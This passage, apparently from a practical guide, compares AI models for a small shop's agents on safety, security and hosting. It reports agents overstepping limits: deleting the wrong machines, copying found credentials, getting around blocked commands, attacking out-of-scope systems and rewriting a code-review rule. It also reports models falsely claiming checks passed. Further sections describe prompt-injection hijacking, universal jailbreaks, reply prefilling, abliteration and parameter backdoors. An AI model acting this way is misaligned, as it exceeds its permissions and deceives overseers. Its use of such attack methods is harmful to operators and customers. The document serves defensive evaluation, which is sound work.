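| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
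| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of tasks, Luna overwrote something in 27 of every 100 tasks, Terra in 19 and Sol in 17. An agent can do well on the first score by doing very little, so the number of tasks it completes also matters. Luna did more damage than Sol and completed fewer tasks.

The two scores together also distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones. Out of 100 tasks, Luna completed 32 without damage, failed 41 harmlessly and overwrote something in 27. Sol's figures were 44, 39 and 17. After a harmless failure, the engineer can simply run the task again or give it to a better model. Overwriting is harder to undo unless the shop has a recent copy of everything the agent can modify.

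OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so Luna won't destroy something in a quarter of the shop's ordinary jobs. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were only 100, the gap between Sol and Terra would mean nothing, and even the gap between Sol and Luna could conceivably be luck. OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to be cautious, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without them. If GPT-5.5 had those instructions in this test, they may account for some of its lead, and the shop could try similar instructions with Luna.

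### Asking before acting

The three GPT-5.6 models score almost the same on a test of whether they ask for permission. OpenAI gives a model operating a computer a written list of the actions that need the user's approval, called a confirmation policy, and checks whether the model follows it.

| Kind of action | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| High-stakes message | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
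| General confirmation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

A later test shows how much depends on the confirmation policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how models behaved in realistic workplace software for email, sales and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI counted unwanted outcomes, such as leaked data or unapproved purchases, with and without the policy.

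| Model | Any unwanted outcome, no policy | Any unwanted outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transaction, no policy | Unauthorised transaction, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |

(The rates for transactions are higher than the overall rates, presumably because OpenAI counted only the tasks in which a transaction was possible.)

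The more expensive GPT-5.6 models didn't consistently cause fewer unwanted outcomes here. Terra, the middle tier, had the lowest rate, and Sol and Luna were close together. The policy more than halved the rate for all three. A company that moved from Sol to Luna would probably see little change in this kind of work if it kept its policy. Its rate could more than double if the policy was lost in the move, which can easily happen when an engineer rewrites the prompt to suit the new model.

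Switching from Astra to Luna is different because Luna's rate with the policy was more than twice Astra's. Astra also did nearly as well without the policy as with it, so a company that has only used Astra may not have needed to write one.

The policy was less effective at stopping data leaks than unauthorised payments. It cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions by four fifths, but Sol's leak rate fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. Luna's leak rate fell from 15.4% to 8.5%, and Astra's didn't improve. A payment is an obvious point for an agent to stop and ask, but an agent that attaches the wrong spreadsheet to an email may not detect that it is disclosing anything.

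The same distinction may explain why Luna did worse than Sol at protecting files but not in office software. Deleting a record in a sales program is a separate action, which a policy can specify. In the workplace test, none of the four models took a destructive action with the policy, and the GPT-5.6 models did so in under 3% of cases without it. In the coding test, the damage can come from an ordinary edit, so the model has to notice for itself that the file contains someone else's work. If this explanation is right, using Luna for refunds, which go through a single payment tool, is less risky for the shop than using it to change code.

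A confirmation policy also needs a person to respond to requests. An agent working overnight will either wait until morning or, if someone has set up an automatic reply, proceed without human approval. Staff who approve two hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. For the most serious actions, limiting the agent's permissions is safer than relying on it to ask.

### Refusing harmful work

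Sometimes the user wants to do harm. A dishonest employee might tell the shop's agent to collect everything it can find about a customer, without using a jailbreak. The earlier comparison of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed that whether the agent refuses can depend on the kind of work as well as the model.

Anthropic made that comparison without the extra safeguards it may use in its products. The computer-use test has 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The coding test has 61 malicious requests, such as building malware, and 61 sensitive but legitimate ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each coding request ten times in Claude Code, its coding agent.

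| Model | Malicious computer use refused | Malicious coding refused | Legitimate coding completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% | 89.42% | 99.82% |

In computer use, Opus 5's lead over the cheaper Sonnet 5 is equivalent to ten tasks out of 112. But among the other expensive models, Mythos 5 did about as well as Sonnet 5, and Opus 4.8 did slightly worse. Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 improved most on requests to compile information about private individuals and to produce fraudulent documents. A dishonest employee of a shop with thousands of customers' addresses might make such requests.

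In Claude Code, Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 in refusing malicious requests is only about two of the 61 prompts, and running each prompt ten times doesn't make it much more convincing. The evidence that Sonnet 5 completes fewer legitimate requests is stronger, since the gap is about five prompts and the other three models all completed more than 99%. This can also weaken the shop's security, because an engineer who can't get the agent to scan the shop's website for weaknesses may give the job to a less careful model or not do it.

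The shop should therefore test refusals through the tools its own agent uses, and include legitimate jobs that sound suspicious.

### Code with security flaws

A coding agent can also do exactly what its user asked and leave a security flaw behind. Suppose a programmer asks for code that copies a customer's name into a space in memory that holds ten characters. If the code doesn't check the length of the name, a longer name will overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use that to take control of the program. The code works for every customer with a short name, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

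A larger model doesn't reliably avoid such flaws, and instructions can matter more than size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* that models can often write secure code but don't do so unless the prompt brings up the relevant danger. Their method, BRACE, adds that reminder in two steps.

First, a separate model reads the programming task and lists likely weaknesses by their entry numbers in CWE, a public catalogue of common software flaws. BRACE discards any entry that isn't in the catalogue and adds the official description and remedy to the rest. Second, the coding model receives the original task with this guidance attached. For the customer's name, the guidance would include a warning about copying text without checking its length.

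The researchers tested this on six open-weight models, from 4B to 31B parameters, writing C++ and Java. With a general instruction to write secure code, the models produced safe code 52.6% of the time on average. With BRACE, the average rose to 92.6%, and every model improved in both languages. Qwen3-8B, one of the smallest, exceeded 94% in each. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, supplied the guidance for all six, so a company copying this setup would still need a more capable model for the first step. It could reuse the guidance whenever the same task came up.

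The advice has to fit the task. Across four of the models and three languages, BRACE averaged 91.2%, but the average fell to 44.2% when the researchers replaced the chosen weaknesses with random ones from the same catalogue. Having the coding model check and repair its own draft reached only 54.9%. A small model may also need shorter instructions than the frontier model it replaces. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, wrote safe C++ 57.0% of the time with the full guidance and 86.6% with just the names and numbers of three weaknesses.

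The same study compared cheaper and more expensive commercial models in August 2026. The table shows the share of each model's code that was safe, averaged over C++, Java and Python.

| Model | No security instruction | General instruction | Guidance for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (cheaper) | 30.5% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (cheaper) | 17.1% | 85.0% | 97.7% |
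| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | 71.1% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheaper) | 21.4% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.9% | 83.3% | 93.9% |

The cheaper model in each pair compared well with the more expensive one. Luna and Sol were within three points of each other in every column, and DeepSeek's cheaper model did better than its more expensive one once the prompt mentioned security. The largest gap in favour of a more expensive model was in Python with the general instruction, and it doesn't show in the averages. Sol wrote safe code 82.4% of the time and Luna 71.8%, a difference of 15 tasks out of 142, but the gap disappeared when the models were given guidance for the task.

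Asking for secure code raised the average from 21.8% to 84.3%, far more than any difference between tiers. If the engineer drops that request when adapting the prompt for Luna, the shop could lose much more security than it would from the model change itself.

The very low scores without an instruction overstate the danger in everyday programming, because some of the tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe method. The researchers also judged the code with a small AI model they had trained on examples from the same dataset. Human reviewers found that it was right on 84% of 142 pieces of generated Python, so a difference of two or three points between Luna and Sol is too small to show which is safer. The judge also counted refusals and invalid answers as unsafe, which could explain part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result.

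Tests that run the code are more reliable, and the larger models did have an advantage in these. Xu and colleagues had each open-weight model write ten programs for each of the 119 tasks in a set called CWEval. They counted a task as solved if at least one of the ten programs both worked and passed the security tests.

| Model | No security instruction | General instruction | Guidance for the task |
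|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7% | 57.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.4% | 87.4% | 89.1% |

With guidance, the 14B model solved more tasks than the 27B model did without security instructions. But the 27B model, which is also a year newer, solved more whenever both had the same instructions. A company would get worse results than these, because someone would have to work out which of the ten programs is secure.

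A company comparing two coding models should therefore give both the same specific security guidance, run the programs they write, and count only those that are both correct and secure. If it scores correctness and security separately, a model can do well with one program that works but is insecure and another that is secure only because it does very little.

### Packages that don't exist

Most software uses packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python. Anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't taken. A model generates package names the same way it generates any other text, so it may recommend a package that sounds plausible but doesn't exist.

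At first this is harmless, because trying to install a missing package only produces an error. But an attacker can ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, note which invented package names recur, and register them. The next time the model suggests one of these names, the installation succeeds. Programmers call this slopsquatting. It is more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent may install the package itself, and the package can then run code with all the agent's permissions. On the shop's systems, that could include reading the password to the order database.

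A smaller model might invent more package names because it can store fewer facts. OpenAI found that its larger models tended to make fewer factual errors in conversations where users had already caught a model in a mistake. This evidence is only indirect, since those conversations weren't about package names. The pattern also doesn't apply across generations, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Luna makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna.

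The shop can cheaply measure how often each model invents package names. The engineer gives both models a few hundred typical programming jobs, runs each job several times, and looks up every package name in the registry. Repeated runs are worth the money because a name that a model invents in every run is much more useful to an attacker than one it invents once in fifty runs. If the engineer finds no invented names in 300 independent jobs, they can use the rule of three to put the rate for similar jobs below about 1%.

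A package name that exists in the registry may still be unsafe, because an attacker may have registered it last month. The engineer should look closely at any package that is new, has few users or doesn't appear in the shop's existing code. The results for the old model also don't carry over, because the replacement will invent different names. A list of blocked names built up over a year with Sol may miss the ones Luna invents. A list of approved packages works equally well with either model.

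### When the more capable model does too much

A more capable model may be more dangerous because it keeps trying after a failure. A strong agent that lacks access to a file may look for another way in, while a weak one may report the failure and stop.

When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed its staff's coding sessions with both models and had a monitoring model grade any misbehaviour by severity. Sol more often took actions at level 3, the second-highest level, which covers actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

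In one case from internal use, a user told Sol to delete three particular virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a shared server. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files without asking. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep the job running. In both cases, the model was trying to finish the work, and nobody had tricked it.

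OpenAI attributes part of the increase to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and says that instructions to keep going can make it worse. Rates remained low, but OpenAI advises users to supervise the model during long coding sessions. A company that can't supervise these sessions could start by lowering the reasoning effort and removing any instruction to keep working until the task is complete.

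The cheaper Luna overreached less than Sol in two tests that OpenAI published in September. In the first test, another model had just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs and Luna in 4.3%, mostly by sending a similar command again.

The second test gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises in which they had to break into one particular system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had put another copy of the text in a neighbouring system that wasn't part of the exercise. Without the usual cyber safeguards, Sol tried to break into this second system in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%, so a smaller share of its attempts succeeded. Luna may have tried less often partly because it didn't notice the opportunity. That would still protect a company today, but the protection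 might not last as cheap models improve.

The newer generation did much better at every price. None of the three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, attacked the second system. Only GPT-6 Luna occasionally tried to get around a blocked command, and it never succeeded. Greater capability therefore doesn't have to bring more overreach.

OpenAI also replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 66 tasks with the old model and 42 with the new one. If the shop's coding agent had the same rates and did 50 tasks a day, it would do something seriously wrong about every 15 days with the old model and every 24 days with the new one. The shop's rates could be quite different, because a mail-order shop doesn't do the same work as OpenAI's engineers. GPT-6 Sol also recognised more often that it might be in a test, but the gap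 in misbehaviour remained when OpenAI removed the tasks in which any model showed signs of this.

GPT-6 Sol costs less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch, so the shop could save money and reduce overreach by moving to the newer model in the same tier. The shop might also get more honest reports. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false claims, such as saying a check had passed when the model hadn't run it, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

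Astra's record is more mixed. In a similar replay of 54,218 tasks, it received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the monitor caught it searching for login credentials more often. In one replay, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote the rule so that it could publish unreviewed code, as the user had asked. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets that weren't part of the task, though it rarely did so when told not to use the internet.

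Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in its own models. When its staff used Opus 5, monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service without permission. These attempts, again made to finish the user's task, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. The figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's because the companies use different monitors and count different things.

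The shop can test for overreach by giving both models jobs that they can't finish without exceeding their permissions. For example, the engineer might leave a colleague's password in a nearby file, then ask the coding agent to correct an order in a copy of the database that it has no permission to change. The agent should report the problem and stop, but an ordinary test would count that as a failure and reward a model that used the password to correct the order.

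## Changing the provider or the hosting

The shop buys a service along with the model, and the service can change even when the model doesn't. GLM-5.2, for instance, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The shop could use it through Z.ai's own service, rent it from a cloud company or run it on its own computer. The parameters could be identical in all three cases, but the filters, the contract and the people who deal with an attack would be different.

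The table lists what a provider may supply and what the shop would need instead if it ran the model itself.

| What a provider may supply | What it does | What the shop would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Block dangerous requests and replies | A filter of its own |
| Abuse monitoring | Finds patterns across many conversations, such as one user trying the same attack fifty ways | Logs, and someone to read them |
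| Incident response | Investigates and contains an attack that got through | A person on call |
| Contract terms on data | Limit what the provider keeps and for how long | Rules for its own logs |
| Patches | Close weaknesses that people find after release | Someone to follow new versions and test them |

The provider of a hosted model has staff who fix weaknesses in its safeguards, and customers rarely notice the fixes. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without any rewriting. An attacker using the best one could get Sol to solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. Further fixes reduced this to zero. The UK's AI Security Institute still found new universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours, though it could see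 more of the safeguards than a real attacker can. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, and the institute expects to find more.

Abuse monitoring can also harm the shop, because OpenAI may restrict or suspend an account that repeatedly triggers its alarms. If the shop offers a public chat window, one customer's abuse could affect the whole shop's service. To prevent this, the shop can send a safety identifier with each request, which lets OpenAI trace the abuse to a single end user. An engineer who moves to another provider should find out whether it has an equivalent.

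### Different protection within one family

A company can lose a safeguard by switching to another model from the same provider. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 names Sol and Terra, but not Luna, as the models it serves with new activation classifiers.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each token. An activation classifier checks them for patterns that suggest the model is about to write something harmful. When it detects one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the reply if it is harmful and resumes sending it otherwise. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model.

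Luna is also protected by a two-stage monitor, as are Sol and Terra. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then reads those and blocks high-risk replies. Luna's first stage uses only an updated version of an older classifier. Sol and Terra also use the activation classifiers, and a flag from either type triggers the second stage. On deliberately difficult cases, the monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk activity in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives no separate figures for Luna, so the card doesn't show how much less the monitor catches without the activation classifiers.

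These safeguards hardly matter for the mail agent. They screen for help with weapons and hacking, so they would probably miss a letter asking for a refund on someone else's order, whether the agent runs on Sol or Luna. The difference matters more for a coding agent, which an attacker could turn against another company's systems, or for a public chatbot whose users may ask for anything.

Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It admits this can inconvenience honest users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex. The shop's engineer might therefore have less trouble using Luna to scan the shop's own website for weaknesses.

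The July card doesn't cover the August version of Luna or GPT-6 Luna, so a company choosing either should check the current card or ask OpenAI which classifiers it runs.

### How long the provider keeps the data

Switching to a cheaper Anthropic model can reduce how much of a customer's data Anthropic keeps. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store what they send or receive, except when it must do so to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements.

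Since 9 June 2026, zero-retention agreements have not normally covered Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic now keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for what it calls Mythos-class models, while its terms for other models are unchanged. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies the rule to every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to version 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception, and does not list Opus. A company with a zero-retention agreement that moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would halve its price per token, and Anthropic would no longer keep its new prompts and outputs for 30 days.

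Renting Fable from a cloud company doesn't avoid the retention rule, because under Anthropic's *Covered Models* it applies wherever the models are sold. But according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a customer with a zero-retention agreement turns retention on separately for each workspace, so it could use Fable in one and keep confidential work in another with retention off.

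The mail-order shop would benefit from this difference only if it first got such an agreement, which Anthropic must approve. Moving from Fable to Opus doesn't shorten the retention period for an ordinary business customer whose data Anthropic already keeps for 30 days.

Retention also has a security purpose. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic wanted the data so it could detect sophisticated misuse by comparing many requests. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms said they couldn't adopt the models on those terms, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's documentation still lists the requirement for Fable 5.2, which came out later. Anthropic has made exceptions for some customers, for example under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme.

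### Government tests of open-weight models

People arguing about open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, tend to mix up how the model behaves, where the data goes, whether someone has tampered with the files and who fixes faults. These issues are largely separate. For example, how easily a model can be hijacked doesn't determine whether its maker receives users' data or the server's owner reads it.

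In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, reported tests of three of these models, all from DeepSeek, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In tests of prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

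The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked. A success rate of 1% against the American models would mean about 12% against DeepSeek's, and a rate of 5% would mean about 60%. The result concerns the models rather than DeepSeek's servers, because CAISI ran the models from downloaded parameters, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

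Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the report a political attack. Hartford makes uncensored models and so has a stake in the argument, but NIST's announcement gives the charge some support. It quotes the American commerce secretary as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford also objects that some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. That is a drawback, though private tests are harder for model makers to train on.

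Hartford's most useful objection is that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, so a reader can't tell whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek or common to open-weight models. The objection is partly wrong, because CAISI did include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But the 12-fold figure compares DeepSeek with frontier models, so it doesn't show whether other open-weight models share the weakness.

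CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a newer and more informative test. It compares GLM-5.2 with closed American models and with other open-weight ones, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models ran as agents in a simulated office. CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks, gave the attacker four possible goals, and hid the attacker's instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, it found the most effective of the 31 attacks on a practice set, then tested that attack on separate scenarios.

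None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test used only one goal, one hiding place and five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Still, CAISI's finding that a Chinese model did well makes it harder to dismiss the agency's methods as political. It also means a company can't judge an open-weight model by its country of origin.

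The American models ran with their providers' safeguards on, while the open-weight models had none added. That comparison is fair for a company choosing between a closed service and an open-weight model without added safeguards on its own machines, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version. The results may not apply to a 4-bit copy.

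There is less evidence on other recent models. CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost, and also tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) assessed Kimi K3's hacking skill and found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when told to. None of the three evaluations includes a hijacking test, so a shop that wants to use Kimi K3 would have to test for hijacking with its own attack messages.

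### Where the data goes

Hartford accuses NIST of failing to distinguish clearly between three ways of using DeepSeek's models. If the shop uses DeepSeek's own app or online service, its customers' letters go to servers in China. If it rents the model from another hosting company, that company's location and privacy terms apply. If it runs the downloaded model on its own machine, the letters stay on that machine. Hartford says anyone can check the last case by watching the machine's network traffic while the model runs.

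This is true of the model file, which only supplies numbers for a calculation. But an agent also has tools, some of which connect to the outside. If it can send email, it can send a customer's address to a fraudster, whether it runs on the shop's own server or in a data centre. Running the model in-house keeps the data from the provider but not from someone who hijacks the agent. To prevent that, the shop has to limit which email addresses and websites the agent can reach.

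CAISI's results may not hold when the model is hosted differently. CAISI didn't use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and warns that tests run through them might give different results, especially on security. A hosting company may add a filter, use a more compressed copy of the model or change the instructions the model receives. The shop should test the model through the service it will use.

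### Whether someone has tampered with the files

Anyone can upload a modified copy of an open-weight model to a public repository. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on these repositories outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined. Most of these copies are probably harmless adaptations, but a developer's name in a model's title doesn't show that the file came from that developer.

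A security executive at GuidePoint says in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* that attackers can insert malicious code into the repositories that hold these models. People in a hurry to adopt AI may not inspect what they download, and the code could run as soon as they load the model. Files in the safetensors format store only the model's parameters, so they can't carry code that runs on loading, but the program that loads them can still contain malicious code.

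Someone could also alter the model's parameters. A tampered model might handle ordinary mail correctly but approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase. The shop's tests would almost certainly miss this, because nobody would think to include the phrase.

Two simple precautions deal with most of this. The engineer can download the model from the maker's own page and compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the maker publishes. If even one parameter has changed, the codes won't match. The engineer can also run the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to the shop's passwords or the rest of its network.

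A matching checksum can't rule out a backdoor that the model's maker put there. Hartford stresses that NIST reported no evidence of backdoors in DeepSeek's models, which is a fair answer to anyone who claims that they contain one. But none of the main findings NIST lists comes from a search for backdoors, so they aren't evidence that the models have none. Holding large refunds for a person's approval would limit the damage whether or not the model has a backdoor.

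### Who fixes faults

When someone finds a new jailbreak for a closed model, the provider can block it for every customer at once. The maker of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which each user then has to download, test and install. The maker may also leave the fault in place. *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak that was already public was highly effective against DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards.

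The hosting also affects whether an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. In another attack from the same tests, the attacker did this to make the model appear to have judged the request safe and started to help. The attack worked 99.6% of the time and took the attacker about two and a half hours. A customer who writes to the shop can't do this, because letters reach the model only as incoming text. An employee with direct access to the server could do it if the engineer leaves the function open, so the shop should switch it off for everyone who doesn't need it.

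An even simpler option for someone with full control of the machine is to remove the model's refusals altogether. CAISI points out that users can do this to an open-weight model through abliteration, which edits the parameters. A company that worries about dishonest staff should therefore restrict who can replace or edit the model file rather than rely on the model's refusals.

### The case for self-hosting

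A company that self-hosts a model decides where its data goes, how long to keep it and who can read it, and no provider can change those terms later. If a hospital or law firm is not allowed to send its files to any outside company, an open-weight model on its own machines may be the only option.

Controlling the model's version also helps security. A downloaded model stays the same until the shop replaces it, so last month's attack tests still apply to the model answering letters today. The maker can't retire it or change it under the same name, and an outside provider can't suspend the shop's account. Open-weight models also make it easier to avoid depending on one supplier, as the executive from GuidePoint told IT Brew.

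A company that runs the model itself can also read its activations, so in principle it could train a classifier on them to detect planted instructions. Customers of a closed model can't do this. Few mail-order shops have the staff for it, but a bank or a large software company might.

Hartford goes further and claims that a local open-weight model is more secure than any cloud service. That depends on who runs it. A shop with one engineer probably protects a server less well than a large cloud company does, and a self-hosted agent's logs contain the same addresses and order histories that the shop wanted to keep from a provider. If nobody updates the server or reads the logs, an intruder could get that data.

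For a small company, renting an open-weight model from a host it trusts may be the better compromise. The contract can specify the exact model version, where the servers are and how long the host keeps data. The company gives up some control but doesn't have to run the hardware.

### Whether an added filter makes up the difference

A company that loses its provider's classifiers can install its own. Makers of open-weight models publish free filters, and Hartford recommends putting one, such as LlamaGuard or Qwen3Guard, on both the input and the output. Some of these filters have strong published scores but can do much worse on attacks they haven't seen.

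In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as legitimate work, such as academic research or a company security review. All ten filters did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

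One possible reason is that the filters' makers trained them on the public prompts or very similar ones. Young can't prove this, and the share of harmless prompts also affects the result. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, without getting worse at detecting harm.

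The table shows separate results for harmful and harmless prompts for seven of the filters. The figures for harmful prompts are approximate because they are calculated from Young's totals on the assumption that each filter treats harmless prompts the same way in both sets.

| Filter | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 30% | 91.2% |
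| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 83% | 44% | 88.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 50% | 48% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 22% | 19% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 59% | 50% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 25% | 95.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49% | 23% | 94.3% |

Qwen3Guard's large drop remains after this correction. LlamaGuard 3 8B's drop of 26 points in overall accuracy almost disappears, because the model caught few harmful prompts in either set. None of the seven models caught more than about half of the new harmful prompts.

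Young also found that smaller filters beat larger ones in two families, but this is weak support for choosing a small filter. LlamaGuard 3 1B caught far more harmful prompts than the 8B version but blocked more than a third of harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2B's lead over the 9B version came from the public prompts, and the 9B version did slightly better on new ones. The results are still a reason to test both sizes before paying for a larger filter.

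The new prompts are limited evidence. Young wrote them with certain weaknesses in mind, and each was a single message in English. The study also left out commercial filters, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But the hardest group of prompts would worry a shop, because its 28 requests were phrased in ordinary business language and even the best filter caught only a quarter of them.

A fraudster's letter may be even harder for such a filter to catch. Young tested requests for harmful content, whereas a planted line saying that the manager has approved a refund contains nothing harmful by itself. To catch it, a filter has to treat instructions in a customer's letter as having no authority. Anthropic's probes, unlike filters for violent or illegal content, are designed to detect this kind of planted instruction, and they cut successful injections in most of the company's coding tests.

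False alarms are a problem too. If Qwen3Guard treated the shop's mail as it treated Young's harmless prompts, it would block about 176 of 2,000 genuine messages a day. A filter's accuracy can also change a lot when the engineer rewords its instructions. ShieldGemma 2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven versions of its prompt.

An attack can also work on the filter, because the filter is a language model that reads the attacker's text. Two of the filters sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron filter did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. The shop's software should therefore hold back any message unless the filter returns a clear verdict on it, and should never show the filter's text to anyone.

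Before relying on a filter, the engineer should test it on the shop's attack messages and a few thousand genuine letters, then on new attacks written after choosing the filter. The final test should cover the filter and the model together, since a filter adds nothing if it catches only what the model would have refused anyway. For refunds, the shop's payment software is more dependable protection, because it can check that the order belongs to the sender and that the shop hasn't already refunded it, without having to recognise an attack.

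## Sending only some requests to the cheaper model

The mail-order shop can move only some of its mail to the cheaper model. A router can pick a model for each message before any model answers. In a cascade, the cheaper model answers first, and the strong model takes over if a check scores that answer too low.

Large providers already route requests between models. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as combining "a smart, efficient model that answers most questions" with a slower reasoning model for harder problems (quoted in Mahmood, 2026, *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*). Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry uses a language model to choose between small, fast models and GPT-5 (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026, *When Efficiency Backfires*). The reported saving is up to 60%, though a typical customer probably saves less.

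### How a router chooses

A router chooses a model before any answer exists, based on the request and sometimes on facts about the available models, such as their prices. The simplest routers use fixed rules, for example sending any message that contains code to the strong model. A request's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, point out that "Is this contract valid?" is short but may need a lawyer's knowledge, while pulling every email address out of a long document is easy.

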